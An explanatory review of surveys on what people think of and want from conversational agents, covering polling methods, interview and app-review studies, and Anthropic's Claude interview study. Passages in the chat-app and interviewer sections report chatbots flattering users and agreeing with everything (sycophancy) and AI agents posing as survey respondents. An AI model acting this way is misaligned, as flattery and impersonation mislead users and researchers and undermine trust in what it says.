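# Surveys of What People Think of Conversational Agents and What Users Want from Them

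## Conversational agents and how surveys measure opinion of them

A conversational agent is a program that people interact with by speaking or writing in ordinary language. Examples are Apple's Siri, OpenAI's ChatGPT and the companion app Replika. Polling organisations, universities and the companies that build these programs have asked people what they think of conversational agents, what they want from them and what worries they have about them. The published results often differ, sometimes several-fold on what looks like the same question. Much of the difference comes from who answered and how the researchers asked the question.

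### Types of conversational agent

Voice assistants were the first conversational agents to reach a mass market. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon released Alexa in 2014 on the Echo, a loudspeaker that listens for spoken requests. The early assistants handled short commands, such as setting a timer or playing a song. Pollsters often measure ownership by asking about the hardware. *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked people whether they had "a smart speaker, such as an Amazon Echo or Apple Homepod".

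Companion apps are built and sold to provide company, friendship or romance. One of them, Replika, appeared in 2017. Its users name a character, choose its looks and decide whether it will be a friend or a romantic partner. Replika had over 30 million users by August 2024, according to *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026). General-purpose chatbots, which are built for many tasks, became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months.

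The line between companion apps and general-purpose chatbots has since blurred. Both now run on large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can reply on almost any subject, so how a product is marketed no longer determines how people use it. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 heavy users of ChatGPT and 101 of Replika and had them rank sixteen roles that the chatbot might play. ChatGPT users ranked "assistant" first and Replika users ranked "friend" first, but both groups ranked "advisor" high, and Replika users ranked "assistant" level with "partner". In interviews, people described using Replika for help with writing and ChatGPT as a confidant. Everyone in the sample used their chatbot for more than three hours a week, so the study shows that the overlap exists but not how common it is among ordinary users.

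"AI companion" has no fixed meaning across polls. A question about Replika and similar apps misses people who use ChatGPT for company, who would be included if the question covered emotional support from any AI. *Polling the Public on AI Usage*, a draft questionnaire by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists ChatGPT, Character.AI and Replika side by side as services a person may have used. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), an Elon University poll, instead selected respondents by purpose, so anyone who used any AI product for emotional or social ends could qualify.

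### What the questions ask about

It helps to keep five things apart, because a person can easily score high on one and low on another.

| What the question measures | Sample wording | Who asked whom |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: what people take an agent to be like | Agree or disagree: AI "cares about my well-being" | Rainie and Husser, people who use AI for emotional or social purposes |
| Expectation: what people think an agent can or should do | "How many years from now will robots/AIs be sentient?" | Manoli and colleagues, heavy users |
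| Concern: what worries them | "I'm concerned about how my personal information will be used" (a major reason, a minor reason or no reason for staying away) | Gottfried and colleagues, people who do not use chatbots |
| Acceptance: willingness to use an agent or to let others have it | How likely are you to use a chatbot "in the next 12 months"? | Gottfried and colleagues, people who do not use chatbots |
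| Use: what people report doing | "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?" | Gottfried and colleagues, all adults |

Acceptance can mean being willing to use an agent oneself or being willing to let other people have one. The sample question in the table concerns the respondent's own future use, which is also what the technology acceptance model, a theory of why people take up new tools, is meant to explain. Manoli and colleagues also gave respondents the statement "I support a global ban on developing sentient AI", which concerns what other people should be allowed to have. Answers about expectation are predictions, which are easy to mistake for wishes. When Rainie and Husser asked "how many people do you think will have important, friendly relationships with AI", a respondent who dreaded the prospect could answer "most" as readily as one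 who looked forward to it.

Use is surprisingly hard to measure, though it looks like the simplest of the five. In the *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), an expert group of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, says its members found that broad questions such as "Have you used AI?" work badly, because people are unsure what counts and often do not know that a product contains AI. The group recommended asking only about conscious use, with concrete activities and named examples. The surveys it compared also cover different periods: the past month in the United Kingdom, three months in the EU's model questionnaire, and twelve months in a survey by the UN Development Programme. Epoch AI's draft uses seven days. A person who tried ChatGPT once in the spring would count as a user in some of these surveys but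 not in others. Results from a single organisation can also be hard to compare over time if its questions change. Until 2026, Pew asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot, and only of people who had heard of them; it now asks everyone "Do you ever use" one.

### Who answers

Most polls on this subject use standing panels, which are groups of people who have agreed to take surveys from time to time. Panels differ in how they recruit members.

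Organisations recruit the members of a probability panel at random from the whole population. Pew posts invitations to a random sample of addresses from the US Postal Service's list, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and the adult in the household with the next birthday takes part. Gottfried and colleagues report that 12% of those approached answered the recruitment survey, 74% of these agreed to join the panel, 40% of the joiners were still active by February 2026, and 87% of the members sampled that month completed the questionnaire. Multiplied together, these rates give an overall response rate of about 3%. The low rate matters less if the people who declined or dropped out would have answered much like those who stayed. Still, the final sample is less random than the invitations, because it also depends on who chooses to take part.

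Members of an opt-in panel signed themselves up, perhaps through an advertisement or a site that offers rewards for surveys. The polling firm YouGov, which did the fieldwork for the Elon poll, uses such a panel. According to YouGov (2026), the firm first draws a random target sample from a large source such as the American Community Survey, a government survey of US households. For each person in the target sample, it then looks for the panel member who is closest on a set of known traits, and these panel members make up the matched sample. The method assumes ignorability, which means that a panel member and a non-member with the same traits would, on average, give the same answers.

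How well a matched web panel represents the public depends on the traits used for matching and on the survey's topic. For the Elon poll, YouGov matched on gender, age, race and education. People who fill in web surveys for rewards may well be more comfortable with new software than others of the same age and education, in which case they will report more chatbot use than the public does. Matching on those four traits cannot correct such a bias. YouGov notes that it could not match on computer use because everyone on the panel has experience with computers.

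After the interviews, pollsters of both kinds weight the answers, counting some people as slightly more than one person and others as slightly less, so that the sample resembles the population. Reuters Institute's *YouGov research methods* gives a simple example in which half of a sample of 1,000 are men but the population is 48% men, so the 500 men count as 480 and the 500 women as 520. In practice, pollsters weight for many traits at once. Weighting can only correct for traits that the pollster has measured and whose true distribution is known from another source.

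Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* provides the best evidence here on how much the type of panel matters. In 2021, Pew put the same questions to about 30,000 US adults from three probability panels and three opt-in sources, then compared their answers with 28 benchmarks from high-quality government data. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Among adults under 30, an important group for studies of chatbots, the opt-in error rose to 11.2 points, compared with 3.6 for the probability panels. Pew had some stake in the result because one of the probability panels was its own, but the earlier studies listed in Langer's *Opt-in Online Research* (2026) reached similar conclusions. Pew did not name the opt-in vendors, and its figures may not apply to YouGov.

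Pew traced much of the opt-in error to "bogus respondents", who say yes to nearly everything. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults answered yes to at least ten of sixteen unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability panels. These respondents most distort estimates of rare behaviour. If 3% of people use a companion app and 8% of a sample say yes whatever the question, the survey will put use at about 11%, nearly four times the true figure, unless the pollster removes these respondents. Langer notes that screening questions also tempt paid respondents to say yes, because those who say no may lose the fee. Some respondents may be AI agents. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that 6% to 41% of respondents on seven online platforms failed tests for AI agents, compared with 2.4% of people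 tested in person. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion, stated in their title, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*.

The meaning of a percentage also depends on its base, the group of which it is a share. Gottfried and colleagues report that 20% of chatbot users use them for emotional support or advice, which is 10% of all adults because about half of adults use no chatbot. In the Elon poll, all 1,000 people in the main sample already used AI for emotional or social purposes, and they made up 27% of the internet-using adults whom YouGov screened. An answer given by half of the sample would therefore represent about 13.5% of the screened adults.

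### The margin of error

Polls usually come with a "plus or minus" figure. For a simple random sample it is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of respondents and p is the share who gave a certain answer, written as a decimal. The square root is the standard error, a measure of how far the result would typically bounce around if one drew many such samples. About 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, hence the multiplier. With 1,000 respondents and p = 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25/1,000) = 0.0158, and 1.96 times this is 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

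Pollsters quote the margin of error for p = 0.5 because p(1 − p) is largest there. At p = 0.1, the same sample has a margin of 1.9 points. Subgroups have larger margins than the full sample. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), gives 6.9 points for a group of 200.

Rainie and Husser report a margin of 3.68 points for their 1,000 respondents, "adjusted for weights". Weighting widens the margin because the answers of a few heavily weighted people then sway the result more. The design effect is the factor by which weighting multiplies p(1 − p)/n inside the square root. Here it is roughly 1.4, the square of 3.68/3.10, so the 1,000 weighted interviews are about as precise as 709 from a simple random sample. A common approximation for the design effect is n × Σw²/(Σw)², where w is each person's weight.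 This gives only 1.002 for the mild example with 480 men and 520 women, so the weights in the Elon poll must vary a good deal more. Pew's margin of 1.6 points for 5,119 respondents also implies a design effect of around 1.4.

The two published margins are not equally well founded, although they look alike. AAPOR holds that a margin of sampling error applies only to probability samples, in which each person had a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* explains that the margin for an opt-in sample has to rest on modelling assumptions. One can read Elon's 3.68 points as a rough guide to how much the result would change if YouGov repeated the same procedure on the same kind of panel, but the figure does not measure whether that panel resembles the country.

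The margin of error can't account for this bias, because its formula contains only the sample size, the share and the spread of the weights. If panel members use chatbots 6 points more than comparable people outside the panel, a poll of 100,000 of them would give a result 6 points too high with a reported margin of 0.3 points. Bias affected a 2024 YouGov survey for the Bible Society, a British charity, which found that 12% of people attended church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018. YouGov later acknowledged in *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* that fraudulent respondents had shifted the key result by a few points, and it says it has since tightened its checks. The charity retracted the study in March 2026. A separate British survey had found no such rise among young adults, of whom 8% were Christian churchgoers in 2018 and 6% in 2024, as Pew Research Center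 noted. Probability panels have biases too, and in the 2021 comparison all three overstated voter turnout by 8 or 9 points.

### How questions and settings move answers

Even in a perfect sample, people may answer inaccurately because of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. In *Underreporting of AI use*, a 2026 conference paper, Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas tested for this bias among 338 university students. About 60% of the students said they used AI, but they estimated that 90% of their peers did. The two figures should match if students report their own use honestly and judge their peers' use correctly. Students may overestimate their peers' use, but when the researchers showed the gap to another group of undergraduates, they mostly attributed it to shame and the fear of seeming incompetent, according to the University of Chicago's *Are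 Students Hiding Their AI Use?*.

People may not always understate their use of AI. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas agreed that the setting matters and that employees whose bosses favour AI might overstate their use. Users of companion apps seem more likely to understate theirs, since Replika users often hesitate to tell others about the relationship.

Some survey methods let people answer sensitive questions without revealing their individual answers. In a list experiment, which Sehgal and colleagues used to ask about AI help with paid online studies, respondents report only how many statements on a list are true of them, not which ones. Some respondents get a list with the sensitive statement added, and the difference in average count between the two groups gives the share of people it applies to. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of the evidence,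 warns that such methods may confuse people or make the topic seem more sensitive.

A question's wording can change survey results by more than the margin of error. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2003, when 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Pew also found that asking for a yes or no on each item tends to yield more accurate answers than asking people to tick all that apply, especially on sensitive subjects. It therefore asks about each purpose of chatbot use separately, whereas the Elon poll has several tick-all lists. This difference in format could explain part of any gap between their results.

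Acquiescence is the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. It is more common among people with less education, and pollsters can reduce it by offering a choice between alternatives. Rainie and Husser used both formats. They asked respondents whether they agreed or disagreed that "AI understands me better than most people", where acquiescence would inflate the apparent warmth towards AI. They also asked whether respondents would rather have a conversation with AI or with friends or family, which avoids presenting a statement to agree with.

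Another limit of closed questions is that people choose from a fixed set of answers the researcher thought of. After the 2008 US election, Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was on a list of five issues, 58% chose it. When people answered in their own words, 35% named it, and 43% gave an answer that was not on the list. A ranking of what users want from chatbots will depend just as much on whether they chose from a list or answered in their own words.

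Interviews can reveal more than questionnaires because the interviewer can ask why. Manoli and colleagues interviewed 30 of their respondents and found people who felt deeply attached to a chatbot while denying that it had "real" human qualities. Their questionnaire had included the statement that the chatbot "is a person", but a middling score on that item could come from someone torn in this way or from someone who had never given it much thought. However, interviews with 30 volunteers, all heavy users, cannot show what share of the public feels the same. An interviewer's presence also tends to strengthen social desirability bias. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults who feel dependent on chatbots, therefore collected written testimonials through an anonymous online questionnaire, but this meant the researchers could not ask follow-up questions on the spot.

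## What users asked of voice assistants and chatbots, 2016 to 2023

Before ChatGPT, much of the research on what people wanted from conversational agents consisted of small interview studies. These record what people tried to do, what went wrong and what they concluded about the agent, but not how common a wish was. The agents studied are now outdated. Siri and its rivals mostly handled one request at a time, and users of the chat apps of 2020 complained that the apps repeated themselves and lost track of the conversation. Language models have since fixed some of these faults, but other complaints had little to do with the quality of the language.

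### Voice assistants and the gap between expectation and experience

For *Like Having a Really bad PA* (2016), Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 regular users of voice assistants by phone or Skype between November 2014 and February 2015. Ten used Siri, five used Google Now (Google's assistant at the time) and one used Microsoft's Cortana, including two people who used both Siri and Google Now. Nine were men, twelve were British, and all had answered a call sent by email and social media. They mostly used the assistants to check the weather or set reminders, often while cycling, driving or minding children. One user counted four to seven steps to set an appointment or alarm by hand on an iPhone, so a spoken command saved effort when it worked.

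People started out speaking to their assistant in full, colloquial sentences, and most expected it to remember what they had just said, but this often did not work. When a user called Allan asked Siri about today's weather and then about tomorrow's, Siri offered to search the web for the words "what about tomorrow". Misheard words were the most common complaint. Four of the five women said their assistant could not reliably recognise their voice. The men had this trouble less consistently, but it was also their most common complaint.

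Luger and Sellen trace part of the disappointment to jokes. All but one of the users had begun by playing with the assistant, often looking for the funny replies its developers had written. A well-timed joke suggests that the speaker understands the situation, and people who had laughed at one expected the same understanding when they asked for something useful. One woman said Siri kept misunderstanding her requests but "nailed the jokes though". Google Now had much less of a personality, and its users described it as a search tool and judged its abilities more accurately. This comparison is only suggestive, because there were just five Google Now users and two of them also had Siri.

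Luger and Sellen describe the mismatch using two terms from the design researcher Donald Norman. The gulf of execution is the distance between what a person wants to do and the actions a system offers. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of working out what the system has done and what state it is in. A screen narrows both gulfs by showing menus and results, whereas a voice assistant gives users almost no such information until it fails. Half of the users said they did not know what their assistant could do, and most could not tell whether it was learning from them or they were learning from it.

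Users adapted mainly by changing how they spoke. They dropped every word except the keywords, slowed down, exaggerated their pronunciation and sometimes put on a different accent. One found that "weather" worked as well as a full sentence. Two users with a strong practical reason to persist tested commands systematically. One of them first told Siri who his parents were, so that he could later ask it to remind him to call his mother when he reached his father's house. Most people were less patient and gave up on a task after two to six failures. Those with little technical knowledge started with higher hopes and were more likely to blame themselves when a request failed.

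How much people trusted an assistant depended on how serious a mistake would be. They would use it to set an alarm or check the weather without looking at the screen, but they would not send a long email that way, and most would not place a call. Allan worried that it would ring someone he had not spoken to for seven or eight years. Even the two committed users checked a message on the screen before sending it, which is hard to do while cycling.

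Language models have largely fixed the problem of lost context, at least by design. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026), a study of voice assistant use by adults with Down syndrome, explains that older assistants typically treated each utterance as a separate request, while newer ones such as Alexa+ and Google Gemini use context and memory to handle follow-up questions. This describes the products, and the study adds that there is still little evidence on how well they serve people with Down syndrome. Users also mostly no longer need to speak in keywords. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) interviewed people about language models they had just used. The models scored better on understanding users' needs than on meeting them, though the scores are rough because software assigned them from people's written answers.

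Mishearing has been a more persistent problem. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) found job applicants frustrated by transcription errors that misrepresented their answers in automated interviews. One applicant believed, from past experience with Siri and Alexa, that the hiring tool could not be using a language model. Applicants who heard that a tool was "AI-powered" expected something like ChatGPT, whereas in 2015 people without technical knowledge had judged Siri against human conversation.

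A text chatbot shows its draft of an email on the screen before anyone sends it, which gives users the check that participants in Luger and Sellen's study wanted. Calls are harder because there is no draft to check, and a wrong call is still just as awkward.

Better agents may not make users happier if expectations rise at the same time. For *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 Reddit posts about language models and chatbots from October 2022 to December 2025, and used a language model to classify the sentiment of those that mentioned a single model. Of these, 38% were negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral. People may well post more readily when something has annoyed them, so the trend over time is more informative than the overall percentages. The share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% to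 46% over three years, even though the models became far more capable. Rising expectations cannot fully explain how sentiment changed, however, because the negative share for Anthropic's models fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% two years later.

### Conversation with people and with machines

Luger and Sellen's users wanted their assistants to follow a conversation, but they may not have wanted a conversation partner. Clark, Pantidi and colleagues (2019), in *What Makes a Good Conversation?*, explored whether people want one by interviewing 17 university students and staff. The interviewer asked each person what mattered in conversations with friends, acquaintances and strangers, wrote down the answers, and later went through the same list again, this time about conversations with machines. Thirteen of the 17 had used a voice assistant, most of them very infrequently.

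Participants repeatedly mentioned four features of conversation between people: common ground, trustworthiness, active listening and humour. They named the same four for machines but meant something much narrower by each. Friends build common ground through questions and shared experiences, but with an agent it meant personalisation, such as a machine that uses rugby analogies because its owner likes rugby. One participant said they would be "quite upset" to think that they had common ground with a computer. Trust in an agent depended on knowing who could access the recordings, rather than on being able to confide in it as in a friend. Participants described a good human listener as someone who wants to hear what comes next, but only expected an agent not to make them repeat themselves. One person called humour fundamental to good conversation, but participants saw it as a novelty in an agent.

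The participants gave several reasons for talking about machines in such practical terms. One compared an agent to a hammer and saw no reason to want a vulnerable or intimate tool. Another saw a difference in status, since a friend can say no but people would throw out a device that did. A third suspected that companies build chatbots mainly for money. Clark and colleagues add that the assistants people knew offered only brief, task-based exchanges, so nobody had much experience of anything else.

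Better technology would address only some of these reasons. People who saw agents as tools only because Siri could not hold a conversation should have changed their minds once agents could. People who objected because of status or money would still object, however fluent agents became. Several participants thought an agent could be good company for someone elderly, isolated or struggling with their mental health, though they showed no wish to bond with one themselves. Later research has examined this difference directly.

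The order of the questions may have sharpened the contrast. Someone who has just spent 15 minutes describing friendship is likely to judge a machine unfavorably when the interviewer reads the same list back. Participants also did not talk to an agent during the study, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that doing so might have prompted different ideas.

Language models can now do a fair amount of what these participants called listening, but not reliably. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) analysed interviews that a language model conducted by voice. The bot restated what the person had said in 7.0% of its turns, and participants who praised its listening pointed to these turns. In another 27.1%, it only acknowledged the answer with phrases such as "wow, that's interesting", which people came to hear as hollow. One participant complained that it kept interrupting. A better model would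 not meet the demand for privacy, which depends on what a company does with recordings. Gottfried and colleagues still listed worry about personal information as a possible reason for avoiding chatbots in their 2026 poll.

### Chat for its own sake

Two studies from the Swiss university EPFL asked what people wanted from programs that exist mainly for conversation, unlike voice assistants, which carry out tasks. For the first, *Social and Emotional Etiquette of Chatbots*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2020) interviewed 18 people in October 2019. They chose people with little chatbot experience because they thought frustration with existing products would limit what people could imagine. None of the 18 had used a program built for open-ended conversation or knew that such programs existed.

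Sixteen of the 18 interviewees were interested in a chatbot with emotional abilities, seven of them strongly, and ten discussed the possibility of becoming friends with one. These numbers appear to contradict what Clark and colleagues had found a year earlier, but they are a poor measure of demand because the interviewer had asked what qualities people would want in an emotionally aware chatbot. That question invites people to describe such a chatbot rather than reject the idea. Their answers are more useful as evidence of what people think such a chatbot should do.

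They did not want it simply to copy their mood. Svikhnushina and Pu summarise the expected responses as follows:

| What the user feels | How the chatbot should respond |
|---|---|
| Happiness | With happiness |
| Loneliness or sadness | With compassion and interest |
| Disappointment | With motivation |
| Frustration | With support that does not judge |
| Anger | By disengaging |

One participant wanted the chatbot to tell an angry user to calm down and to threaten to switch itself off. Several said they wanted a response to their particular problem as well as someone to vent to. They expected familiarity to grow slowly, as it does with a new acquaintance, and thought gushing replies from a near-stranger would be odd.

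The same people listed what could go wrong. They feared that intruders could use emotion to get at their money, that an operator might store embarrassing things they had confided, and that people might withdraw from human company. A few worried that an agent would show them only views they already held. One participant imagined a user's distress if a system failure wiped the chatbot's memory. Something similar happened in 2025, when OpenAI replaced the model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. A study of the protests that followed, which Rahimzadeh and colleagues cite, found that some users felt they had lost a friend.

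In *User Expectations of Conversational Chatbots Based on Online Reviews*, Svikhnushina, Placinta and Pu (2021) examined users' reviews of chat apps on Google Play. Reviewers mostly valued the entertainment, but they wanted future chatbots to behave more like humans, above all by dealing with emotions, expressing them and paying closer attention to the user.

Placinta (2022), the second author, looked for users' wishes in app reviews in a report apparently from the same project, *Discovering User Motivations and Experience of Open-Domain Chatbots Through App Reviews*. The report started with 275,954 reviews of apps that included Replika, SimSimi and the therapy chatbot Woebot. Removing short and neutral reviews left 75,790. A search for phrases such as "wish" and "would like" cut these to about 5,000, and a topic model, which groups texts by the words they share, cut them to about 3,000.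 Placinta then sorted the reviews by keyword under politeness, entertainment, attentive curiosity and empathy, four qualities from *Key Qualities of Conversational Chatbots*, a survey-based model of what makes people accept a chatbot. Placinta kept only the reviews under attentive curiosity and empathy, and a final reading by hand left 169.

Memory was the most common wish, with 49 mentions. Learning from outside sources and showing more emotion had 22 each, help with managing one's own emotions had 16, and jokes, games and stories had 11 in all. This ranking is weaker evidence of what users wanted than it seems, because Placinta had already set aside the reviews filed under entertainment, and wishes for attention and empathy were bound to dominate the rest. "Remember", "learn" and "emotion" were also among the keywords used to select reviews for the final pool. Memory may well have been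 what users missed most, but the method would have favoured it in any case.

Placinta's analysis of current satisfaction avoids this problem by using 480 reviews spread evenly over apps with poor, fair, good and excellent ratings. Two people coded the good and bad points each reviewer mentioned, and a regression estimated how strongly each point was associated with the reviewer's mood. Shared interests, politeness and a sense of humour were associated with the best moods, and prying personal questions, sexual remarks and repetition with the worst. The pattern for willingness to recommend an app was somewhat different, with company, caring and expressed emotion being stronger predictors than fun. However, this model explained only 17% of the variation, compared with 64% for mood.

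Reviewers who called their chatbot by name gave it 4.1 stars on average, and those who wrote "it" gave 3.1. The gap could mean that people like a chatbot more when they see it as a person, but it may also partly reflect which app they were reviewing. Replika, whose users name their character, was among the best-rated apps in the set.

Several of these wishes now seem modest, since the language models behind current chatbots can discuss almost any subject and *Interacting with Alexa* lists memory among the features of the new assistants. There is less evidence on empathy. A student thesis by Alizada, a review of studies of health care chatbots, reports that people generally found generative AI chatbots more empathetic than older rule-based ones, but also that language models have raised users' expectations. Users may therefore be dissatisfied with a chatbot that they found adequate when researchers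 tested it a few years earlier.

Human-like conversation also creates new problems. In 2023, Haque analysed 6,245 app-store reviews of ten mental health chatbots and found that users welcomed human-like conversation but lost interest when a chatbot made wrong assumptions about them. One of Placinta's reviewers complained that a chatbot "always agrees with me" and wished for a different perspective. Another found it empty to hear every five minutes how awesome they were. Researchers now call this tendency to agree with or flatter the user sycophancy. Language models still appear to do it, since participants in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* noticed the bot's stock admiration and discounted it.

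### Which tasks call for emotional skill

Interviews and reviews leave open how far the wish for emotional skill depends on what the agent is for. Hernandez, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Affective Conversational Agents*, tested this with a questionnaire, which 745 employees of a large US technology company completed. It described 32 uses of an agent, from writing code to crisis support. For each one, respondents indicated whether they would like the agent to have any of three skills:

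- perceiving emotion, such as detecting disappointment in a user's message
- responding to emotion, for instance with congratulations or an offer of help
- simulating emotion, as in "Your success brings me joy too!"

Averaged over the 32 uses, 66% of respondents wanted an agent that perceives emotion and 62% wanted one that responds to it, but only 35% wanted one that simulates emotion, presenting feelings as its own. Respondents made the same distinction in written comments, where they worried that simulated empathy could be insincere or manipulative.

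The task also made a large difference. The share who wanted at least one of the three skills was 84% for writing personal emails and messages, but only about 50% for help with writing code faster and more accurately. By category, the share averaged 84.5% for emotional support and mental health and 80.8% for creative work, compared with 63% for productivity and time management and 59.5% for data analysis and research. Simulated emotion was most welcome in creative work and emotional support. Email probably scored high because a message to another person needs the right tone, even if the writer doesn't care about the agent's feelings.

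Respondents were more divided over support for people in distress than these averages suggest. Asked to name the ideal use of an emotionally skilled agent in their own words, 27.7% chose mental health and emotional support, more than any other use. Asked for the worst use, 18.6% named emotional support or health care, second only to tasks that call for objectivity, at 32.5%. Another 17.2% named situations that require authentic emotion and human contact. People who select emotional skill for crisis support may only mean that an agent doing that job should notice how the caller feels, and could still think that a human should do it.

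Hernandez and colleagues also gave each person an overall score, the percentage of the 32 uses for which they wanted at least one skill. About 220 people scored 100 and about 30 scored zero. A respondent could score 100 by asking every agent to perceive emotion and none to simulate it, so a high score does not mean that someone wanted every skill. Extroverted and conscientious people scored somewhat higher, as did those who said they manage their feelings by rethinking a situation, but these relationships were weak.

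The respondents were not representative of the public. They all worked in one industry, 70% were men, and 56% were software developers or engineers. More than half had less than six months' experience with conversational agents. The overall percentages might differ in other groups. The differences between tasks and between skills are more reliable, because the same people rated all of them.

### Whether users want an agent to resemble a person

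On this question the five studies appear to contradict one another.

| Study | Whom they studied | Do users want an agent to resemble a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Luger and Sellen | 14 users of voice assistants, interviewed | In following a conversation, yes; human-like jokes misled them about its abilities |
| Clark and colleagues | 17 university students and staff, interviewed | Mostly no; an agent is a tool |
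| Svikhnushina and Pu | 18 people with little chatbot experience, interviewed | Mostly yes, including emotional responses |
| Svikhnushina and colleagues | Users of chat apps, through their reviews | Yes, more than the apps of the time did |
| Hernandez and colleagues | 745 technology workers, by questionnaire | Depends on the task; more want it to notice feelings than to display its own |

Some of the contradiction comes from different ideas of what "resemble" covers. People in several of the studies wanted an agent that understands ordinary speech and remembers what they told it. Clark and colleagues classed the wish for memory as personalisation, a practical matter. Placinta, working from app reviews, counted it under attentive curiosity and described it as something one would expect of a normal person. Two researchers could therefore report opposite findings about human-likeness from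 the same request. The substantive disagreement is about emotion and friendship.

The kind of agent explains part of the difference. Clark's participants had Siri and Alexa in mind, while the Google Play reviewers had installed an app in order to chat, so the reviews mostly left out people who saw no point in chatting with a machine. Hernandez and colleagues provide the best evidence that the task also matters, since they varied the task but kept the same respondents.

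It is harder to say how much the method contributed. Clark and colleagues had people compare machines with their friends, while Svikhnushina and Pu had them imagine a future chatbot that already understood emotions. Either framing could have pushed answers toward what the study found. But the two studies also differed in their participants' experience and the type of agent they asked about, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the method.

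More recent work gets around the problem of framing by looking at which replies people choose. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, devised a score for how human a text sounds. It uses GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how probable the text is after "He said" or "She said" and how probable it is after "It said". For a text s, the score is

T(s) = log [ (P(He said s) + P(She said s)) / P(It said s) ]

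Cheng and colleagues used a score that is positive for text more likely to come from a person, such as "Hello!", and negative for text less likely to, such as a line of computer code. They applied it to large collections of paired replies to the same prompt, one of which had been preferred. The preferred replies sounded less human on average. This held within every topic they examined, though not for greetings. In a smaller user study, people felt that pleasantries such as "happy to help" made a reply longer and less informative. They found phrases such as "I can imagine that feeling" misleading, since a language model cannot do what the phrase describes. Chatbots now often produce this kind of simulated emotion without being asked, though only 35% of Hernandez's respondents, on average, had wanted it.

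*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) asked a hundred people to compare AI answers with answers from real users of an online platform, and to say separately which seemed more human-written and which they would rather like or endorse. They judged the AI's answers less human in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred them in 60.4%. The paper notes that answering both questions on the same screen may have influenced the results.

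Averages like these hide strong feelings on both sides. In *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), some participants found human-like AI text "more friendly and relatable", while others called it "creepy and less helpful". People's preferences between single replies are also weak evidence of what they want from an agent they talk to every day for months. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Manoli and colleagues, found that heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika were drawn to emotional warmth and personal replies, and equally to constant availability and endless tolerance, which no human friend could offer.

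## What 80,508 Claude users told an AI interviewer they want

In December 2025, Anthropic had its chatbot, Claude, interview users about what they wanted from AI. Within a week, 80,508 people had taken part, compared with 745 in the questionnaire by Hernandez and colleagues and 14 in Luger and Sellen's interviews. Anthropic published the results in March 2026 as *What 81,000 people want from AI*. The company believes this is the largest qualitative study ever conducted, ahead of two earlier projects with around 60,000 participants each. The questions were about AI in general, so many answers have little to do with conversation, but thousands of people talked about emotional support or dependence.

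### How the interviews worked

A pop-up in Claude's app invited people to talk about their "vision for the future of AI". Anthropic says it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account, though its announcement (Anthropic, 2025) limited the study to Free, Pro and Max users who had signed up at least two weeks earlier. Participants came from 159 countries and used 70 languages. The interviewer, Anthropic Interviewer, was a version of Claude instructed to conduct interviews. It asked a fixed list of main questions and wrote follow-up questions based on each person's answers.

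One participant published a full transcript in a blog post, *anthropic research subject #80,508*. The opening matches that of a second published transcript, *[INT.001] Anthropic Research Study*. The conversation, which Claude said would take 10 to 15 minutes, went in this order:

1. What was the last thing you used an AI chatbot for?
2. If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI help you with?
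3. Why does that matter to you? (several follow-up questions)
4. When has AI taken a step towards that vision?
5. How might AI develop in ways that go against your vision or values?
6. Is there anything else we should understand?

Claude then sorted the transcripts using classifiers, which here are instructions Anthropic wrote for assigning each conversation to categories. Claude assigned each person one main wish but any number of concerns. It also rated each person's attitude to AI from 1 to 7, noted their occupation if they had mentioned it, and picked out quotations.

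### What people wanted from AI

| Main wish | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Handing over routine tasks to concentrate on harder work |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Personal growth, health, emotional wellbeing, companionship |
| Life management | 13.5% | Schedules, organisation, less to keep in mind |
| Time freedom | 11.1% | More time for family, hobbies and rest |
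| Financial independence | 9.7% | Income and economic security |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Progress on disease, poverty or climate |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | Starting and growing a business |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | A personal teacher |
| Creative expression | 5.6% | Making art, games, music or books |

Another 1% named no wish. Professional excellence was the most common wish, but life management, time freedom and financial independence together accounted for 34%, so more people wanted relief from some burden than wanted to do better work.

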